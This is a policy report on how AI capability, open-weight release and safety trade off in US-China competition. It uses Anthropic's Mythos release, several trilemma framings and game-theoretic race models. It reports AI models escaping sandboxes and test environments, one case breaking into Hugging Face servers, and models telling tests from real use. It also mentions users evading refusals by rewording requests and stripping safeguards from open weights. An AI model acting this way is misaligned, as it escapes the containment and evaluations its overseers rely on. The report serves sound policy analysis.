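# Trade-offs among AI capability, openness and safety in great-power competition

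## Frontier capability, open access, safety and the two leading powers

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text and software, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer with little guidance. A few companies, nearly all in the United States or China, build the most capable ones. Governments and developers in both countries want the most capable models, since military and economic strength may come to depend on them. They also want broad access, so that firms, researchers and public bodies can use the models, and safety, meaning protection against misuse, accidents and models that act against their developers' intentions.

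These aims conflict to some degree even within one country. Competition between the two countries intensifies the conflict, because a developer that spends extra months on precautions may lose its lead, the gap (usually given in months) between its best model and its nearest rival's.

### Weights, compute, chips and fine-tuning

An AI model is essentially a large collection of numbers called weights. They set how strongly each unit in a large network of simple calculating units acts on the next, which determines how the model responds to what a user types. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. During training, software feeds text and other data through the network, measures the errors in its predictions and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors.

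Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Developers also need them after training, because every answer to a user takes compute. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Since October 2022, the US government has applied export controls, which forbid sales abroad or require a licence for them, to the most powerful of these chips.

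Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A medical company might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and developers use related methods to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training, and anyone who has the model's weights can do it. A competitor without the weights can still train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

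### Capability and why states value it

Capability means the range and difficulty of the tasks a model can do. A frontier model has general capability at or near the highest that exists at the time.

Military planners in both countries have openly stated their interest in AI. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Pete Hegseth, the head of the US War Department, told a Senate committee, in testimony quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is not on the list because of a dispute over its safety restrictions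 on military use.

On the Chinese side, the best public evidence comes from procurement notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to help commanders make decisions and choose targets, tools to detect American ships on and under the sea, and, in one case, a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they are better evidence of experiment and ambition than of weapons in service. The set also excludes classified projects. Civilian models feed into this work too. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents, over six months of 2025,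 for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

*How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), an opinion piece from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that American companies will spend roughly $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and computing power. Much of that spending is a bet that customers will pay more for the best models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing stock-market listings whose valuations depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. Governments also value AI capability for attacking and defending computer networks, which the example at the end of this section discusses.

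### The range of openness

There are several levels of access between open and closed AI, though public debate tends to divide AI into just those two categories. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven. The table below reduces them to five.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What control the developer keeps | Example |
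|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Full control | Google's Flamingo |
| Selected partners | Approved organisations use the model on agreed terms | Chooses users, can monitor them and end their access | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Hosted access | Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface | Can monitor use, block requests, repair faults and withdraw the model | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
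| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough hardware can run, copy and fine-tune the model | Can publish a new version but cannot recall the old one | DeepSeek's R1 |
| Full release | Anyone can also study the training data and code, and rebuild the model | As for downloadable weights | OLMo, from the American institute Ai2 |

Models in the first three rows are closed, meaning that people outside the company can use them, if at all, only through servers that the developer or a partner runs. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. A developer can move a model down this table at any time, but cannot move it back up after publishing the weights.

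Politicians and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what most developers disclose. Open-source software comes with everything needed to inspect and rebuild it. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and training code, so users can run and modify the model but cannot determine what went into it. Some models are released in full, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives OLMo as an example, but none of the developers that lead on capability releases its models this way.

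Open weights let a university or a small company build on a model it could never have afforded to train, adapt it to a minority language, and keep confidential data on its own machines. Independent researchers can also test an open model more thoroughly than they could through a company's interface. Open models are often much cheaper to use. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that for many routine tasks the cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones. Open weights matter to states too because, as Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues, the race is also about who uses the models and how. A country whose models run in other countries' offices and ministries gains influence there, even if its models are not the most capable.

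### Safety and the security of weights

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, for example by having it write malicious code or supply laboratory instructions for a dangerous pathogen. Accidents happen without ill intent, as when a model invents a fact or writes faulty code and someone relies on it. Misaligned behaviour occurs when a model works competently towards something its developer did not intend. One way to test for it is to place a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and see whether it breaks out. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was better at finding software flaws and less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

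Developers try to prevent misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests and by filtering inputs and outputs. These safeguards help, but users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testing before release could miss dangerous abilities because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

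Safety in this sense differs from the security of the weights, which means preventing their theft and matters only if the developer has not already published them. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that gives criminals useful advice. A foreign intelligence service could also steal a model with excellent safeguards and then remove them. Stolen weights would give the thief much the same powers as an open-weight release, but the public would get none of the benefits. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed, although research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

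### The two leading powers and their developers

Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes the AI world as bipolar. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. By May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for training and running models. China had 15 percent, leaving 10 percent for everyone else. The counts are now old, and the number of models does not measure their quality. But because training is expensive, the distribution of computing power explains much of why so few countries compete at the frontier. Skilled people are also concentrated in the two countries. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Other powers, including the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and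 the Gulf states, mostly hope to gain an advantage in one part of the industry or to benefit from using AI well rather than inventing it.

Private companies do most AI development. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The US government therefore depends on firms that it does not own and that understand their technology better than their regulators do. Segal argues that in China the Communist Party is more clearly in command and steers private effort towards state goals, though the interests of companies and the state do not always coincide there either.

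The leading American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). SpaceX, which makes Grok, also competes. American labs generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, but some release the weights of less capable ones. Meta helped popularise open weights with its Llama models from 2023, and OpenAI and Google offer open-weight families alongside their best closed models. The chip designer Nvidia has the Nemotron series, and the start-up Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model in July 2026.

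By contrast, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, finds that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Z.ai also release open-weight models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's Llama. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed that they no longer needed to. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has since released the weights of some of its flagship models.

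Many foreign developers have adopted these models. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to hundreds of models. That ranking probably overstates their popularity, since it omits customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The models are also no longer far behind in capability. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at its launch later in 2026, ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on one independent index.

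### One model, many users: the case of software flaws

Every large program contains errors, and some let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. Finding such a flaw takes the same work whatever the finder plans to do with it. The program's maintainers can repair it, an army can use it to enter an adversary's networks, and criminals can use it to steal data or extort money.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated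 tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

If the developer keeps such a model secret, criminals gain nothing from it. If the developer shares it with its own government, that government gains a powerful means of attack. The maintainers of OpenBSD gain nothing, and their flaw stays open to anyone who finds it by other means, including a rival state with a similar model. Secrecy also doesn't protect the government's own networks. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* that testing of Mythos uncovered vulnerabilities in secret US government systems. Outsiders would also know very little about how the model behaves inside the company.

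Anthropic chose a defender-first release, in which selected defenders receive a model before anyone else can use it. About 50 organisations had access at first. Anthropic added some 150 in June, by which time the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). Repairs have been much slower. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in September. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. By November, 217 were marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). This count may omit repairs that companies quietly made to their own code. Even so, about nine in ten findings had not reached the ledger, which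 suggests that much of the delay comes before a maintainer begins a repair.

Hosted access for all paying customers would reach many more defenders, and the developer could watch for abuse and cut off abusers. But a defender's request often looks exactly like an attacker's, so a filter strict enough to stop criminals will also obstruct people trying to patch their software. In April Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, and said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. By October it was offering vetted security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, with less blocking than ordinary customers face. This arrangement leaves a private American company to decide who counts as a defender. Segal raises the possibility that such firms could also cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute over,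 say, taxation.

If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can run the model without permission. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program could scan it at home, and a hospital abroad could check its systems without sending their code to a foreign company. A criminal gang could also strip out the model's safeguards and work unobserved. Foreign armies could use the model too, and a licence that forbids this is weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

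A developer weighing these options must also guess what its rivals will do. If another company is about to publish the weights of an equally capable model, withholding its own gives defenders only a little extra time, and the cautious developer loses customers in the meantime. Such guesses are hard to get right. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reported, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, though a high score on general benchmarks does not prove equal skill at breaking into computers.

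## Whether the three aims form a trilemma

To say that AI capability, openness and safety form a trilemma is to claim that a state can fully achieve any two of them, but not all three. Full capability here means having a frontier model, full openness means that anyone can download its weights, and full safety means that the risk of serious harm from the model stays acceptably low.

The argument for a trilemma is that a frontier model can help people do serious harm, and its developer can control who uses it only while the weights stay private. A state that wants to have the best model and limit the harm must therefore restrict access. If it also wants open access, it has to settle for a weaker model or accept the harm.

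### What each pair gives up

A state would combine capability with openness by letting its developers publish the weights of their best models as soon as they were ready. Universities, small companies and foreign ministries would get the strongest tools for the cost of running them. The harm would fall on the victims of misuse, since nobody could cut an attacker off. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a history of the AI lab DeepMind, describes an attack that was stopped by a cutoff in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, a podcast from July 2026. Attackers in Mexico used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to steal data, and the two companies ended the attack by closing the attackers' access, which the publisher of an open-weight model could not do.

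Kimi K3 comes close to this pairing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint test by British and American government institutes in which K3 helped develop attack code and carry out offensive cyber operations, and its safeguards blocked neither. But K3 was well behind the leading American models on these tasks, so its release did not make the most dangerous abilities of the time available to everyone.

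If capability means a lead over a rival, publishing a model also reduces that lead, because a downloadable model is as available in Beijing as in Washington. The country that published it may keep an advantage in chips and in knowing how to build the next one, but it no longer has the better model. For a state that cares mainly about its lead, capability and openness conflict even if safety is ignored.

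Combining capability with safety means testing a model and then hosting it or limiting it to selected users, as with Mythos Preview. This disadvantages the people whom the developer leaves out. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out that early access to Mythos went to Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and that a head start for defenders helps little if it only reaches companies of that size. Munga (2026) argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that developers in Africa choose models on practical grounds, such as what they can afford, what they can get and how much control they keep. A hosted model can do badly on all three, because its owner sets the price and the terms.

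Those who do get access become dependent on the supplier and its government. Mallaby recounts that in June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic not to provide Mythos to non-Americans, the company switched it off for everyone. A decision in Washington could halt the business of a European petrochemical firm that relied on such a model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls general reliance on a few such suppliers "digital feudalism".

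Openness with safety means releasing only tested models that trail the frontier. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in about five years. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI postponed the release for extra testing and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind the best closed models, including its own GPT-5, which came out two days later.

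Under this policy, users who need open weights, perhaps because they handle confidential records, must use weaker models. The state may also lose influence abroad if a rival publishes something better. The safety it gains in return declines over time, because a model's danger depends on its abilities rather than its rank. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the frontier advances quickly, a model can trail it by half a year and still have abilities that alarmed governments when they first appeared.

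### Other trilemmas for AI

The best-known AI trilemma involves three different aims. In *The AI Trilemma* (Foreign Affairs, February 2026), Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby argue that national security, economic security and societal security conflict with one another. In Mallaby's later summary, American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, keep innovation alive and calm an anxious public, and these goals partly conflict.

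The outcome would depend on which two of these corners a government put first. A government that prioritised national and economic security would let companies build and deploy quickly, and workers would bear the disruption. If it prioritised national and societal security, it would restrict models and slow their adoption, and the economy would grow more slowly. If it prioritised economic and societal security, it would spread cheap models widely while protecting jobs and incomes, and would accept more danger from hostile states and criminals.

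Openness is not one of the three aims, but open weights can serve economic security by making AI cheap and damage national security by giving anyone dangerous abilities. Two national security goals may also conflict: staying ahead of China and keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. Mallaby thinks Washington focuses on the first and neglects the second. He would give up some of the chip controls that hold China back if China agreed to limit the spread of dangerous models.

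Elbaum and Mallaby regard limits on open weights as impractical unless China takes part, because if the United States alone banned open-weight models, users could download Chinese ones instead. In June 2026, Mallaby estimated that China was about eight months behind and expected it, if current trends continued, to release an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. For closed models, he favours compulsory government testing before release, as with aircraft and medicines.

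The essay also proposes a "risk tax" on developers, which they could reduce by doing safety research. At 5 percent, the tax on a $1 billion model would be $50 million. A developer that spent $200 million on safety research could claim a 25 percent credit, also worth $50 million, and owe nothing.

A developer that did no safety research would pay $50 million in tax, while one that spent $200 million on it would owe nothing. The research would therefore add only $150 million to the developer's costs, or 75 cents for each dollar spent. That could persuade a company that already expects some commercial benefit from the work. A company in a close race might prefer to pay the tax, and a Chinese competitor would not face it at all.

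Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, argues that for its AI rules to serve human rights, a jurisdiction needs the ability to enforce them on the main developers, technological power, and a credible commitment to rights. China can enforce its rules and has much of the technology but subordinates rights to party control. The United States has the technology but governs it weakly, and the European Union has the commitment but builds few frontier models. Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026) offers another version of the trilemma, using the three terms in its title.

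Risse concedes that a single jurisdiction could in principle meet all three conditions. He still uses the word "trilemma" because the three regimes are fairly stable and other countries have to position themselves among them. His claim describes the present situation, and any claim that capability, openness and safety form a trilemma should be limited in the same way. No developer has published the weights of the world's most capable model with safeguards that users cannot remove. This is good evidence about the limits of present methods, but it doesn't prove that nobody ever could.

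### Impossibility or price

The trilemma of international economics has a firmer basis. It holds that a country cannot combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an interest rate of its own choosing. If money moves freely and investors consider two currencies equally risky, both must offer the same expected return:

home interest rate = foreign interest rate + expected fall in the home currency

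When investors trust a fixed exchange rate, they don't expect the currency to fall, so interest rates at home and abroad have to be equal. Suppose the central bank sets its rate at 2 percent while the rate abroad is 5 percent. Investors borrow at home, sell the borrowed currency and lend abroad. To hold the exchange rate, the bank must buy its own currency with foreign reserves, which eventually run out.

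No such equation connects capability, openness and safety. They conflict because frontier models give attackers serious help, users can strip the safeguards from weights they hold, and defenders repair weaknesses too slowly to make that help useless. These facts could change. If researchers found a way to build lasting safeguards into published weights, for instance, a state might release a frontier model at acceptable risk. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for the United States to pursue such safeguards, along with ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release. Both are still research goals, and developers cannot yet rely on them at the frontier.

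One conflict between openness and safety is nearly impossible to avoid. As AISI notes, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, improve its safeguards and withdraw it. The trilemma is therefore true by definition if safety includes these abilities. If safety means a low risk of harm, whether the trilemma holds depends on the particular model and on how well society can defend itself.

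Even in economics, the choice is less stark than the triangle suggests. The historian James (2015) observes that actual policies fall between the corners. Klein and Shambaugh (2013), in *Is there a dilemma with the Trilemma?*, measured how much these compromises achieve. When the US central bank raised interest rates by about 1.8 percentage points from 2004 to 2005, countries with open capital markets and currencies fixed to the dollar, which have the least freedom to set their own rates, raised theirs by only 0.9 points on average.

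The compromise of loosely fixing a currency gave countries some control over their interest rates, but temporary controls on a few kinds of capital gave them none. *Rounding the Corners of the Policy Trilemma* (Klein and Shambaugh, 2015) finds that partial controls generally fail unless they are quite extensive, because investors move their money by other routes.

Restrictions on AI can leak in the same way. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, obtained results comparable to Mythos's by running older open-weight models on the same programs. The institute concludes that Anthropic had restricted one model while the capability spread elsewhere. This may overstate the leak, since finding flaws is easier when someone else has already shown which programs contain serious ones. Still, restricting one model adds little safety if people can download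 others that are equally useful.

Özcan and colleagues propose a different kind of compromise, in which a developer opens a model in stages and each stage depends on the developer showing that the model is safe. This would let the many models that pose little danger circulate freely. But publishing a model with dangerous abilities would still be irreversible, however many stages came before it.

The other half of the claim, that a state can have any two aims in full, is also doubtful. Giving up openness does not guarantee safety. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that the models combined several previously unknown software flaws to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*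 (2026), Amodei, whose company keeps its weights private, calls for slower growth in capability so that work on preventing harm can keep up. If he is right, capability and safety conflict at the frontier even when developers keep their weights private.

On this evidence, the trilemma describes real trade-offs, but how much of one aim a state must give up to gain another depends on the model, the available safeguards and how its rivals behave.

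### Where the conflict eases

Releasing a model to defenders first partly eases the trade-off, because they can begin repairs before similar abilities spread. CEPS suggests that the lag between closed and open models could give defenders enough time, if early access reaches more than a few large companies.

Some safety work also makes a model more useful. Customers do not want an AI agent that invents facts, deletes the wrong files or attacks a server it was told to leave alone. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 showed gains in both capability and safety. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. The commercial benefit is clearest for work that prevents accidents and misaligned behaviour. Protection against misuse is harder to sell because filters also obstruct legitimate customers.

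*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) extends this reasoning to whole countries. It argues that a nation can compete without giving up regulation, and that governance lets a country deploy a powerful technology while managing its risks. Part of the support for this comes from research on whether environmental regulation can lead firms to innovate. AI may differ, because a lead of a few months matters more to an AI developer than to a firm in most polluting industries.

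Public trust matters most if the country that uses AI best will win the competition. Mallaby believes it will, because questions of liability, customer consent and supervision slow the adoption of new models by companies and armies. He warns that a modest economic shock can have large political effects. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated about 2 million American jobs over 12 years, a small share of the labour market, yet it turned much of American politics against open trade. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* makes a similar point about nuclear power, where accidents reshaped public acceptance and regulation for decades. It argues that one serious misuse of an open-weight model could lead governments to restrict all such models. Neither analogy shows how much a given safety measure would increase adoption.

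The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that openness can improve safety, because more outsiders can find and fix a model's weaknesses. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*.

A closed model could also offer some of the independence that draws other countries to open weights. Mallaby suggests that the United States let foreign governments hold the off switch for models used in their territory, if they have a competent safety institute to operate it. A European firm would then no longer fear the White House cutting it off, and its own government could still cut off an attacker. The United States would have to give up leverage it has already used.

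### Where rivalry tightens it

A country gains less safety from each sacrifice if it acts alone. OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss and tested the model. The Centre for Future Generations recounts that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Users worldwide could then choose a model without a public risk assessment from its developer, so OpenAI's caution protected them less than it would have without competitors.

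A government that considers banning open weights faces the same problem. Chinese labs are already the default source of such models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). Hedlin argues that an American withdrawal would make the world less safe, because Chinese models would fill the gap and American researchers would lose their best means of spreading better safeguards. A ban would still reduce the number of capable models in circulation, and it would prevent American developers from publishing anything more dangerous than what China already offers, though that benefit shrinks as Chinese models improve.

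Rivalry also affects how much a lead helps safety. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would strengthen efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Hedlin thinks agreement would be easier if both countries had frontier open-weight models, since their commitments would then be comparable. An American proposal to restrict a kind of model that only China makes would look like an attempt to weaken Chinese industry.

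Individual developers have even less room to slow down than governments. Mallaby recalls that some early researchers hoped a single lab would build advanced AI on behalf of humanity and could test each version as slowly as it liked. Several labs in two countries now compete. If Google stopped work because it judged the danger too great, the others would continue, and Google would lose its influence over how they did so.

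## How a race lowers effort on safety

A developer that would rather be careful may still cut its precautions if a rival could otherwise overtake it. Researchers have studied this pressure by using mathematical models to work out when cutting corners gives a developer an advantage, and by running experimental games to see what players do in those situations.

### The two-team race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

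A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety s. The follower can accept defeat, in which case the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e). Or it can overtake, which requires it to set its own safety just below s − Δ, so that its savings on precautions outweigh its lower capability. Its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ. Overtaking is the better choice if

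s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e. If its lead is at least e, it can take complete precautions.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.6, the leader can choose safety as high as 0.33 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and the risk of disaster is then 67 percent. The follower's expected payoff is 0.33 × 0.4 = 0.13 if it accepts defeat and at most 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.13 if it overtakes. If the leader chose safety of 0.5 instead, the follower would expect 0.2 from staying behind and almost 0.3 from overtaking. It would overtake with safety just under 0.3, so the leader's extra caution would raise the risk of disaster to 70 percent.

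A longer lead allows more safety only if enmity does not grow in proportion. Widening the lead to 0.3 while enmity stays at 0.6 raises the level of safety the leader can maintain to 0.5. If enmity also rises to 0.9, the level remains 0.33 (0.3/0.9). A government that extends its lead through measures its rival considers hostile could therefore be no more able to take precautions than before. However, the follower cannot take less than zero precautions, so a lead of 0.2 always allows safety of at least 0.2.

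*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to show what the race costs the teams themselves. If S is the winner's expected safety and each of n teams is equally likely to win, a team's average payoff is

S/n + (n − 1)(1 − e)S/n

For two teams with enmity of 0.6, each team's average payoff is 0.7 × S, where S is the level of safety. That is 0.7 with complete safety, but only 0.23 with safety of 0.33. Both teams would be better off if both took full precautions, but a follower that is 0.2 behind could then gain by taking fewer.

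### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when nobody knows in advance how capable each team will turn out to be. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill mostly decides the race, and a low μ means that skipping precautions can easily decide it. They then compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

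| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because they narrow the gap between the best two. With n teams, that gap averages μ/(n + 1), so it falls from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five. But extra teams lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

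The researchers were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team then cannot tell whether the race is close enough for a small cut in safety to affect who wins. When enmity is high, knowing everyone's capability is usually most dangerous, because teams that are close to each other then know it. When enmity and μ are both low, knowing only one's own capability can be more dangerous, as the last column shows.

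This result should not be taken as advice to keep rivals uninformed. The model assumes that teams may lack information about their rivals but never hold false beliefs about them. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a competitor that overestimates its rival may overinvest in capability, which makes the race riskier than it would be with full information. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other over time and finds that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

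### Openness and the size of the lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that publishing AI research narrows developers' leads over their rivals. He used "openness" to mean the prompt release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, which is broader than releasing model weights. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work close to the frontier.

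A narrow lead can keep a careful developer from pausing or accepting weaker performance, either of which safety might require. Suppose a method of controlling an AI takes six months to install and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind a less careful rival. Similarly, if the safe version of a system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead.

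In the formula, openness reduces the lead, Δ. If publication halves a lead from 0.2 to 0.1 and enmity, e, stays at 0.6, the level of safety the leader can maintain falls from 0.33 to 0.17. But Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust, which would reduce e. If publication halved both Δ and e, the level of safety would stay the same. Which effect is larger probably depends on who is sharing with whom. Two universities may come to trust each other through joint work, but Chinese labs' use of American research is unlikely to make Washington feel less threatened.

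Bostrom worried that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives. But he thought openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was plausibly good. He also thought that outsiders could contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans, and that wide access made a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI.

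### Newer models of rivalry

In the 2013 model, a state minds its rival's success. A state may also mind its rival's capability as such, even before anyone has won. A simple way to write this is with a rivalry coefficient, ψ, for how much it minds:

benefit to a state = its own capability − ψ × its rival's capability

A state cares only about its own progress if ψ is 0, and only about the gap between its capability and its rival's if ψ is 1. Suppose a precaution lowers a state's capability by 10 points and ψ is 0.8. A state that takes the precaution alone loses 10 points of benefit. If its rival takes it too, each state loses only 10 − 8 = 2. Intense rivalry therefore reduces the loss from matched precautions, but not the loss from acting alone. Acting alone leads to a larger loss if the rival benefits, for example by attracting the careful state's customers. If that adds 5 points to the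 rival's capability, the loss grows from 10 to 14.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a different pressure, from the cost of checking AI's work. Using AI to carry out a task keeps getting cheaper, but checking the result still takes scarce human time. A firm that uses unchecked systems keeps the gains and leaves much of the risk to others, so skipping the checks can be rational for the firm and harmful for everyone else.

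Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race speeds up development and why. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety and chooses how much of the rest to use for making its models more capable. In this model, a race harms safety because researchers have had less time to learn how to control AI when each new level of capability arrives. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same argument without the mathematics, and adds that fierce competition draws people and AI systems away from safety research.

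Two forces make the labs go faster than would be best for them as a group. The first, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe destroys every lab's business, but each of three equal labs counts only its own third of the loss. The second is the contest for commercial leadership, in which a head start improves a lab's odds of winning a prize that some lab will win anyway.

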